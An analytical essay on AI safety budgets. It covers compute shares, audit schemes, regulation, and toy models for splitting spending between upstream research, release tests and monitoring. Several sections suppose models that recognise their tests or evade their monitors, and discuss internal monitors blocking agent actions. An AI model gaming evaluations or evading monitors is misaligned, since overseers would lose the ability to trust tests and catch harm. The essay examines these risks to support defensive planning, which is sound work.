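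Other developers can learn from a disclosed incident without paying for the investigation. The disclosures about Hugging Face prompted similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, according to IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. But the company that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment alone, so it may investigate and publish too little, as companies may with other safety research that competitors can copy. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

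The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its decisions while drafting and editing its report, but it stands by the conclusions.

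## How much is spent on AI safety now, and how large should the budget be?

OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the company's riskiest work only (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. If the riskiest work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute (an invented share), monitoring would add 2% to the total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so monitoring would cost about $1 billion.

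Anthropic's broader estimate is that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). The company wants such reporting to become regular. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate compute, how far AI has automated their research, and how well people oversee AI agents.

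The 6% figure is rough because, as Gan points out, it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Someone else sorting the same jobs might have arrived at 4% or 8%, and another week might have included an unusually large training run. Anthropic doesn't normally account for its compute this way. It says in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

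We can estimate what 6% means in dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If the other 73% was all research, safety's 6% share came to about 4.4% of the total, or $240 million in the quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because free users and staff also use some of that 73%. The estimate excludes salaries.

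Compute is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A quarter of a company's researchers could work on safety and use only 6% of its research compute.

Neither company divides its figure between development, release decisions and monitoring, and no funder or government appears to publish such a division. Anthropic's 6% may leave out much of its monitoring, since filters that check customers' requests might not count as research. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, one of its internal monitoring systems checked more than a billion actions by AI agents and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest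 priority. These counts don't show what monitoring costs or how much harm it prevents. But people read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000, which suggests that reviewers' time is scarcer than compute in monitoring.

### Earlier targets

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

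The pledge would also have shrunk quickly as a share of OpenAI's computing capacity, which roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. A fifth of what the company had in 2023 was only about 2% of what it had two years later. Such a pledge keeps its value only if it also covers future compute.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety.

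A newer proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), ties the share of compute spent on safety to capability. ECI is Epoch AI's index of how capable models are, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20–30% of the cost of building a plant. The proposal assumes that danger doubles with every five points, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. By that rule, an attack at 205 points could do about 150 times as much damage as one at 169. The most damaging AI attack so far cost perhaps $3–6 billion by ptd's figures, so the equivalent at 205 would cost $440–880 billion, a range that includes the roughly $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster.

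None of these targets comes from a comparison of costs and benefits. The figure for nuclear builders' safety spending is an average for a different industry, and it doesn't show whether an AI developer's next million spent on safety would avert more than a million in expected losses. One practical advantage of a fixed share is that outsiders can see whether a company has kept its promise, if they can check its accounts.

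### Could an outsider check the figure?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a way for a company to report how much of its computing goes to capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. The proposal's main aim is to slow that research down. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

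Larsen and Dean's blog version (2026) gives an example of a company's compute before and after it shifts resources away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. The share for misuse filters nearly triples, but so does the customer use they have to check, so filtering per customer does not increase. The larger gain for safety may be extra time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year.

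Accounts designed to enforce a limit on capability research would be less useful for dividing a safety budget. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capability at all, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that companies will try to relabel their work to get around a limit, so it is better to count some harmless work as capability research than to miss work that speeds up progress.

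This makes sense for enforcing a cap, but it would leave a lot of upstream safety work uncounted. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a typical capability activity, so a company that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data might get no credit for it. Release decisions also have no budget line of their own, because evaluations are grouped with programming agents under the company's internal use of models.

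An auditor must also verify two things, according to Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The compute the auditor can see must match the company's account of it, and the company must have no other compute that the auditor can't see. A company could pass the first check honestly and still do its capability research on chips it rents elsewhere.

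For the first check, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects classed as outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in this category belonged to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

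Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would exceed the 4% their example company initially spends on safety and other non-capability research combined. In that case, an audit could confirm a large cut in capability research but couldn't reliably tell a small safety budget from none.

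Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and track measures such as its compute allocation. This would be an improvement, though the public would have to trust the evaluators' reading of evidence it can't see.

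### Why spend early?

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate programming to when it surpasses the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The reference split of 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety is an assumption, but it is fairly close to what Anthropic's figures imply.

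Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 · (½ + ½ · √(s / 5%))

where s is safety's share of compute. Half of what a developer learns at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute. It might come from studying models already in use, for instance. The square root gives the other half diminishing returns, so raising the share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only half.

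The risk of catastrophe in any month is

(risk at the current level of capability) · e^(−S)

At the 5% share, eight months of learning halve every later risk. In the main version of the model, this knowledge never becomes obsolete, so the earlier a discovery is made, the more of the 18 months it makes safer. Early discoveries also come before most of the danger, because at full speed three quarters of it arises in the second half of the capability gains.

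Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period, or about two months' worth. If the developer spreads this loss evenly, safety research's share of compute rises to 14.8% throughout, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it spends more on safety at the start, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss of services. The best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway through the capability gains. A simpler plan that puts 26% into safety until 30% of the gains have happened, and 5% afterwards, does almost as well, with a 52% risk.

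Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers. Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so a tenth of it in the first month is only an eighth as much as a tenth in month 18, and early AI systems are less useful. This advantage relies on Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. If safety researchers learn more when they have more compute, waiting looks somewhat better, although knowledge gained early would still give protection for more of the period.

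By inference, the advice to spend early applies to upstream research, whose results can carry over from one model to the next, but not to monitoring, which protects people only while it is running. A developer that cut its monitoring halfway through would do so just as its models became more dangerous.

### Who should give up the compute?

Moving a unit of compute to safety reduces the danger by about 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But slower progress also delays better models and the end of the period, when capability research stops and its compute becomes available for other uses.

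The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, delay causes a large loss of service, and taking compute from customers provides about a third more safety per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If they could use none of it, taking compute from capability research provides about a third more. The better source switches when customers would end up with about 63.5% of all compute.

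The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how compute is divided now. If capability research takes more than 64% of it, slowing that research sacrifices less than serving customers less, however much compute customers can use. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% also includes free users and other internal uses, so capability research may take less than 64%.

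### How large a sacrifice would be worth it?

Gan treats the size of the sacrifice as an input and tries several values. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under the best plans found, assuming customers could use all the compute that capability research eventually frees.

| Services customers give up | Customers provide all the extra compute | Capability research may also slow down |
|---|---|---|
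| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

Returns diminish quickly. The first 11.5% of services brings a fall of 24 percentage points. Raising the share from 34.5% to 69.1% takes three times as much and brings a further fall of 13 points.

If the model is right, even that last step is worthwhile as long as the harm from permanently losing control of AI would be more than about 2.7 times the total value customers would get from the developer's models during the 18 months. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the harm would have to be more than about ten times that value. Most people would consider the harm far greater than either threshold.

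But the model's numbers are assumptions, including the functions that determine how dangerous each level of capability is. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also published the disclosure proposals. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes that safety research works, its results can't be evidence that it does. For someone who already believes it works about that well, the results are advice on when to do the research and who should pay for it.

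Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%, which the 11.5% sacrifice reduces to 14%. The plan removes just under half of the total hazard over the period, as it does when it reduces the risk from 75% to 51%. The second result therefore restates the first from a lower starting point, and doesn't test whether safety research is that productive.

The assumption that danger ends with the period matters more. In a version of the model where the danger continues afterwards, an 11.5% sacrifice with constant shares leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe, so a temporary increase in safety spending is far from enough.

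A regulator may not have to wait for better evidence before choosing how to split the compute. Gan compared fixed shares chosen before anyone knew how productive safety research was with shares chosen afterwards. For the 11.5% sacrifice, the difference in risk was at most 0.15 percentage points. The exception was safety research that also makes models more capable, where choosing beforehand could raise risk by up to 5.9 points. This is another reason to want a clear line between the two kinds of research, though Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can draw one exactly.

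### What other economic models leave open

Several other economists have modelled parts of the problem, and Gan summarises how their work differs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study a race in which each firm chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. Their model includes competitors, which Gan's represents only by a deadline, but it doesn't address when to spend because each firm chooses only once. Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on reducing AI risk and closes with the question of whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

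Two other models bear more directly on the choice between stages because they include how society learns about a new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), people learn about the risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology gradually. In Gans (2025), people learn from using the technology, which generally favors faster adoption.

The disagreement affects how long a developer should study a model before releasing it. If most flaws are so rare that only wide use reveals them, like the prescribing mistakes in the acne example, the developer should release early and spend heavily on monitoring. If researchers can find most flaws by studying the model for longer, delaying release is worth more.

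None of these models divides safety spending between training, release tests and response. They also don't specify whether a developer could withdraw an AI model after learning that it is dangerous. Learning from use is much riskier if the developer can't withdraw the model.

### Why developers may spend too little, and in the wrong place

A developer that pays for safety work gets only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical example, $1 million spent on monitoring mostly protects the developer's own customers, who might otherwise leave, while the same amount spent on upstream work mostly protects people who aren't its customers.

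| | Harm avoided | Share of the harm the developer would bear | Developer's own saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream work | $6m | 10% | $0.6m |
| Monitoring and response | $3m | 60% | $1.8m |

Upstream work and monitoring are both worth funding for society, and upstream work is the better of the two. But the developer would lose money on upstream work and gain from monitoring, so it would spend too little overall and put all of it into monitoring.

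Economists who study invasive species find the same problem between neighbouring countries. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin, 2026) models two regions that share a pest. When each region counts only its own costs, it has too little reason to remove pests that would otherwise cross the border. In the simulations, cooperation always lowered the total cost. It also made eradication possible from a wider range of starting populations, so some infestations became permanent only when the regions acted separately.

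A planner responsible for both regions wouldn't spend more on every measure. If another pest does equal harm in either region, the planner spends nothing on stopping movement between them, because that only changes where the harm occurs. Some AI safety spending may also only move harm elsewhere. A filter that drives criminals to a competitor's equally capable model reduces the developer's incidents but not the number of victims. A regulator that judged developers by their own incident counts would reward such a filter.

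Response is also more visible than prevention, so managers may favor it to help their reputations. This would add to the preference for dependable control that cautious managers showed in the zebra mussel simulations.

OpenAI introduced its expensive monitoring only after the break-in, but Constantin reports that a test result also led to the changes in August 2026. Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A developer can therefore also give up something valuable in response to a worrying test result. Anthropic likewise says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep up.

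### Which stage do the rules favor?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, mainly favors release decisions and monitoring. Six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company is to have internal teams that make sure the controls work, independent auditors who assess them, and a board committee that oversees the results. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31.

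Gan notes that the accord doesn't require any compute for safety research. Upstream work might still benefit if auditors find problems that only better training can fix. But it is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a company ran a test than to confirm that a new training method made its models safer, so a company preparing for an audit has a reason to spend on tests.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties and a similar emphasis. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*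 (2026).

A maximum fine also limits how much the law can induce developers to spend on safety. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion has a 20% chance of receiving the maximum fine of $1.5 billion if it neglects a precaution. The expected fine is $300 million, which would justify a precaution costing $200 million but not one costing $500 million, even if the second would avert $5 billion of harm to other people. Losing access to the European market could cost the developer far more than the fine, so that threat is the stronger incentive. Both incentives may be weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since the law may not cover them.

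Lawsuits, by contrast, need not favor any stage. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the harm it caused, $1 million of upstream work would save it $6 million and the same spending on monitoring would save it $3 million, so its interests would match society's. California's case against OpenAI could move developers toward paying for more of the harm they cause. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

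In practice, developers will pay for much less than all the harm. Victims can't always trace the harm to a particular model, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster cost ten times the developer's total value, the threat of a lawsuit would make the developer take into account at most a tenth of the damage. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no court to hear the case. Liability is therefore least effective at deterring the largest disasters, which are the most important to prevent.

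Lawsuits could also discourage monitoring. A developer that keeps detailed records of its agents' misbehavior can stop more incidents, but it also creates evidence that victims can use against it. Courts could reduce this problem by treating poor records as a sign of negligence, so that a developer gains nothing by failing to monitor its agents.

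## How would one divide a fixed budget?

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still have to decide how much to spend on each stage. The small model below can help. It simplifies the pest model of Kompas and colleagues, and all its numbers are invented. For rats on Barrow Island, Rout, Moore and colleagues (2011) found that the best spending on each measure depends on how effective that measure is and how much damage each stage of an invasion does. The model below requires the same two kinds of information.

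### A model with three measures

A developer has $10 million. It spends x on upstream work, y on the release gate and z on monitoring and response, all in millions of dollars. The expected loss that remains is

e^(−ax − by) · (F + V · e^(−cz))

where F is the fixed loss and V the growing loss if the developer spends nothing. Upstream work and the gate make incidents rarer, so they reduce both kinds of loss. Monitoring shortens incidents, so it reduces only the growing loss. The numbers a, b and c measure how effective the three kinds of spending are. Suppose that a = 0.10, b = 0.15 and c = 0.40. The first million then removes about 10% of the whole loss if it goes upstream, 14% of the whole loss if it goes to the gate, or 33% of the growing loss if it goes to monitoring.

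A small extra amount of money cuts the remaining loss at the rate a upstream, b at the gate and c·s in monitoring. Here s is the share of the remaining loss that still depends on how fast the developer detects an incident:

s = V · e^(−cz) / (F + V · e^(−cz))

As monitoring gets more money, s falls, while a and b stay the same. The developer should therefore fund monitoring as long as c·s is greater than both a and b, and then put everything else into upstream work or the gate, whichever has the higher rate. If d is the higher of a and b, monitoring should get

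z = (1/c) · ln(V(c − d) / (F · d))

unless the budget runs out first. It should get nothing if c·s is below d from the start.

The table applies this rule to a flaw in a model that can be recalled, to an irreversible release such as published weights, and to a developer that must address both dangers from one budget. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Recallable flaw | Irreversible release | Both |
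|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss, growing loss | 10, 90 | 90, 10 | 100, 100 |
| Best spending upstream | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best spending on the gate | 3.2 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Best spending on monitoring | 6.8 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Loss under the best plan | 9.9 | 22.3 | 43.2 |
| Loss if all money goes to the gate | 22.3 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Loss if all money goes to monitoring | 11.6 | 90.2 | 101.8 |
| Loss if each measure gets a third | 14.7 | 40.3 | 54.9 |

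For the recallable flaw, s starts at 90%, so monitoring's rate is 0.36, more than twice the gate's. After $6.8 million is spent on monitoring, s has fallen to 37.5% and the two rates are equal. For the irreversible release, monitoring's rate is only 0.04 at the start, so monitoring gets nothing. Nagaraj and Lee similarly found that detection gets nothing once the attacker's capability passes a threshold.

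A developer facing both dangers spends much less on monitoring than one facing only the flaw, because money for the gate protects against both. This assumes the same tests work for both dangers. If the gate could only catch the irreversible danger and monitoring could only limit the flaw, the best plan would be $4.3 million for monitoring and $5.7 million for the gate, with a loss of $68.6 million. A developer therefore needs to know which dangers each test covers before using the model.

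The formula for monitoring doesn't include the size of the budget, so if the budget in the last column shrank from $10 million to $5 million, the whole cut would come from the gate. Similarly, most of the cuts in the pest budgets fell on foot-and-mouth prevention.

### If the tests stop working

Suppose models learn to recognise the tests, and b falls from 0.15 to 0.05. Upstream work now has a higher rate than the gate, so the gate should get nothing. A developer facing both dangers should spend $7.3 million upstream and $2.7 million on monitoring, which leaves a loss of $64.6 million. If it didn't notice the change and kept its old plan, the loss would be $103.4 million.

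For the irreversible release alone, the whole budget should move from the release decision to development. The loss would then be $36.8 million instead of $60.7 million.

### What the model leaves out

Barnes, Arthur and Bloomfield (2020), in *A Stochastic Economic Framework for Partitioning Biosecurity Surveillance Resources*, argue for models simple enough to apply easily to different pests. Because the model used here is simple, it never allocates money to both upstream work and the gate unless a and b are equal. This result depends on the assumption that every million spent on the gate removes the same share of the remaining loss.

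The best split changes if the gate can stop only some dangerous models. Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeated tests, that half of them always behave well when tested. The gate's effect then changes from e^(−0.15y) to ½ + ½ · e^(−0.3y). The first dollar spent on the gate is as effective as before, but upstream work becomes the better choice once the gate has $2.3 million. Because of these diminishing returns, the best plan for both dangers shifts money from the gate to the other two measures, with $4.95 million for upstream work, $2.3 million for the gate and $2.75 million for monitoring.

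Testing at the gate also delays useful products. If each $1 million spent on tests causes $2 million in delay costs, spending the whole budget at the gate costs $42.3 million in the irreversible case ($22.3 million of harm and $20 million of delay), compared with $36.8 million for spending it all upstream.

Upstream spending is worth more if the research also makes later models safer. Suppose the next model will be as dangerous as this one. If more than half of the research's effect carries over to it, a small amount of upstream spending removes, per million, 0.10 of one model's loss from this model and more than 0.05 from the next. The total is more than 0.15, which is more than the gate removes per million.

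Set-up costs and minimum staffing tend to make a measure not worth funding at all. In the case with both dangers, monitoring improves the result by $1.4 million over spending the whole budget on the gate, but a set-up cost of about $210,000 would cancel that gain. For the recallable flaw, monitoring would still be worth funding if it cost $5 million to set up.

The model also combines monitoring and response into one activity. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show that evaluating a deployed agent has no value if the results can't affect repairs. They suggest looking at how findings are handled to see whether evaluation or repair capacity is scarcer. The next dollar should go to repairs if findings wait in a queue, and to more evaluation if engineers deal with them as they arrive.

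### Models and attackers that adapt

Models that evade their monitors lower c. If c falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the loss from the recallable flaw rises from $9.9 million to $20.3 million, but the best monitoring budget falls only from $6.8 million to $5.5 million. Monitoring is still the best way to reduce most of that loss, even though it is much less effective. If the same models also recognise tests, both b and c fall, and upstream work should get a larger share of the budget.

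Human attackers adapt too. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the division of a safety budget as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. Airports and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols.

Suppose reviewers can check either medical or programming requests each day, and checking prevents any attack of that type. An unchecked attack does $30 million of harm in medicine and $10 million in programming. If the reviewers always check medicine, the attacker chooses programming and does $10 million of harm. If they check medicine on a random 75% of days and programming on the others, the expected harm is $7.5 million whichever target the attacker chooses. Randomizing the checks can therefore make the same monitoring budget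 more effective.

Attackers may also give up if the defence is good enough. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers spending on finding weaknesses and on repairing them. If the existing defences already deter attacks, further spending on either is wasted. Otherwise the best plan may be to spend enough to deter attacks, to leave the defences as they are, or to improve finding, repair or both while attacks continue. The three-measure model uses smooth curves, so it leaves out the sudden gain when an attack stops being worthwhile.

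### How wrong can the numbers be?

The evidence on each stage shows that nobody knows a, b and c for real safety work. A common check is to vary each number and see how the plan changes. For the developer facing both dangers, lowering b by 30% doubles the best monitoring budget, and lowering c by 30% reduces it to zero. Even so, when any one number moves by 30% in either direction, keeping the original plan is at most $1.8 million worse than the best plan.

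This check would miss the error that matters most. A 30% fall takes b to 0.105, which is still just above the 0.10 for upstream work. But if models recognise the tests, b falls by two-thirds, and keeping the original plan costs almost $39 million. It is better to work out how far each number would have to move before the money should go to a different measure, and then judge whether a move that large is plausible.

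Estimates can also look more certain than they are. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises "incredible certitude", the reporting of exact numbers that rest on weak assumptions. One remedy is to calculate the full range that the data allow. Suppose a developer knows what happened in 80% of its incidents and contained 60% of those in time. If it contained the same share of the rest, the overall figure is 60%. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

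### Choosing without probabilities

If the developer can't say how likely models are to recognise its tests, it could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. For the irreversible release, that means spending the whole budget upstream, even if the tests probably work. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, known as minimax regret, is usually less pessimistic. A plan's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best plan the developer could have chosen if it had known the truth.

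| Plan for the irreversible release | Loss if tests work | Loss if models recognise them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $10m to the gate | $22.3m | $60.7m | $23.9m |
| All $10m upstream | $36.8m | $36.8m | $14.5m |
| $3.9m to the gate, $6.1m upstream | $30.3m | $44.7m | $7.9m |

The mixed plan isn't the best in either case, but it avoids the largest mistakes. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options might be better, minimax regret always mixes them if mixing is possible. If the gate could be better by as much as G and upstream work by as much as U, the gate's share is

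G / (G + U)

With G = 14.5 and U = 23.9, the formula gives the gate 38%. It assumes that the developer chooses by lottery or divides many similar cases between the options. Dividing a single budget gives 39% instead, because returns diminish.

Gan used minimax regret to find the fixed compute shares that lost so little compared with waiting for better evidence. A serious weakness of this method is that it gives a one-in-a-thousand possibility as much influence as a likely one, so someone has to decide which possibilities are realistic enough to include.

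Info-gap theory instead favours plans that tolerate large errors in the estimates. *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the search for Asian house geckos on Barrow Island. The method needs a model of the outcome, a limit the outcome must not exceed, and a way of measuring how far the estimates might be wrong. Here the outcome was the cost of a search good enough to detect a population of eight geckos. The best guess was AU$11,143, but a budget of exactly that would leave no room for error. A budget of AU$40,000 would be enough even if every estimate were wrong by up to about 37%.

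Waiting until there were 20 geckos made the plan more robust, since a budget of under AU$39,000 would then be enough even with errors of 50%. But this robustness protects only against overspending. The managers would get it by detecting the geckos later, and according to the study, waiting for still larger populations could make eradication harder.

The answer can also depend on how large a loss the planner will accept. Suppose the developer facing the irreversible release thinks the percentage error in b, its estimate for the gate, could be twice as large as the error in a, its estimate for upstream work. If the developer can accept a loss of up to $40 million, the gate is the more robust choice, because it stays within that limit even if b is 39% too high, while upstream work exceeds it if a is more than 8% too high. If the developer can accept $60 million, upstream work is more robust.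 It stays within the limit even if a is 49% too high, and the corresponding margin for the gate is 66%, which is less than twice as large.

Neither limit makes the gate safe against models that recognise tests, since b would then be 67% lower than estimated. Info-gap works outwards from a best guess, so it helps least when that guess is badly wrong. A critic's web page, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), quotes a similar warning from Hayes and colleagues that users should explain why the method suits their problem, rather than simply claim that it handles severe uncertainty.

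### Which measurement is worth paying for?

Before dividing the budget, the developer could also try to find out whether models recognise its tests. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that they do. Without further evidence, the best plan for the irreversible release is to spend everything upstream, with a loss of $36.8 million. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose the gate if models don't recognise the tests and upstream work if they do. The average loss would then be $29.6 million, so knowing the truth is worth $7.2 million, which economists call the expected value of perfect information.

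The cost of finding out has to come from the same budget, but the developer should still be willing to pay up to about $1.8 million for a reliable answer. It shouldn't pay anything to measure c more accurately in this case, because monitoring would get no money unless c were at least two and a half times the estimate.

Li, Keller and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Weighing the unknowns* to choose an insect to control musk thistle, an invasive weed. The best insect differed between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, so a manager facing a new invasion might not know which to release. If one insect had been best everywhere, more research would have been a waste of effort. In a fuller analysis, knowing how the weed grows would cut its expected growth rate by 8.5%, knowing how well each insect works would cut it by 10.5%, and knowing both would cut it by 15.6%. Uncertainty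 about the treatment therefore mattered at least as much as uncertainty about the weed.

Gan's results show how much the choice of measurement can matter. Learning whether safety research also advances capability would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, but learning whether it is only weakly productive would not reduce it at all. Capability gains change how much safety research a regulator can choose without exceeding the limit on lost services, while productivity barely changes which plan within that limit is best. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they develop it.

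Some measurement can happen during ordinary work. Robinson, Burgman and Cannon, in *Allocating surveillance resources to reduce ecological invasions*, point out that border inspectors must divide their effort between catching as many contaminated items as possible and learning how common contamination is. An AI monitoring team has a similar choice. If it reads only the transcripts that a filter has flagged, it will find more incidents this week but never learn how many the filter misses. Reading some unflagged transcripts at random would give an estimate of c.

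Measurements can mislead when different people make them at different times. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Its reliability improved by about half a standard deviation between March and August 2026, but the raw scores levelled off when a stricter reviewer joined. The researchers could correct for this because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. They also estimated that an evaluation of this agent becomes too uncertain to be useful after about five weeks, though that figure is imprecise.

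### A procedure for dividing the money

A laboratory, a funder or a regulator could follow these steps.

1. Decide whose losses count and which resource is scarce, such as money, compute or skilled staff.
2. List the main dangers separately. For each, estimate how much harm would happen before anyone could react and how much would depend on the speed of the response.
3. For each measure, estimate what share of the remaining loss the next block of spending would remove. Count only what it adds to existing work, and use a range if the evidence is weak.
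4. Give each block to the measure that removes the most loss, after subtracting any cost of delay. If a measure needs a minimum team, compare plans with the whole team and without it.
5. Find out how far each estimate would have to move to change the plan. If no plausible error would change it, go ahead.
6. If a plausible error would change the plan, pay for the measurement most likely to reveal it, provided that the measurement costs less than it is worth. If there is no time to measure, use a mixed plan that limits the largest regret.
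7. Set a date to repeat the exercise. Zhang and Esposito's model implies that if a system changes four times as fast, the developer should evaluate it about twice as often.

A laboratory can do all three kinds of work and has the best data, but it may count only its own losses. Suppose it bears 60% of the loss from a recallable flaw and 10% of the loss from an irreversible release. With the earlier values of a, b and c, it would best protect itself by spending $4.5 million on monitoring, instead of the $1.3 million that is best for society. This would raise the loss to society from $43.2 million to $51.2 million. A laboratory can avoid this by using the whole loss in step 3, including the part that falls on other people.

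A funder usually can't read a developer's logs or stop a release, but it can pay for research that several developers will use. If three equally dangerous developers adopt the same training method, a small grant for that method removes 0.30 of one developer's loss per million spent, compared with 0.15 for money spent on one developer's release gate. The funder should therefore choose research on training methods unless the developers would have paid for it anyway. It could also pay for independent studies of whether models recognise when they are being tested, since every developer needs the answer.

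A regulator can require developers to spend their own money, so inspectors may be its scarcest resource. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission's AI Office and national safety institutes must divide limited resources between several kinds of risk. It argues that they can't rely on probabilities alone and should analyse misuse separately from loss of control. For irreversible releases, a regulator unsure whether tests work could require evidence from both development and testing, as in the mixed plan. For recallable flaws, it would do better to require fast reporting and a tested way to withdraw the model. It should also inspect at random, because a developer that knows what the inspector will check has a reason to neglect everything else.
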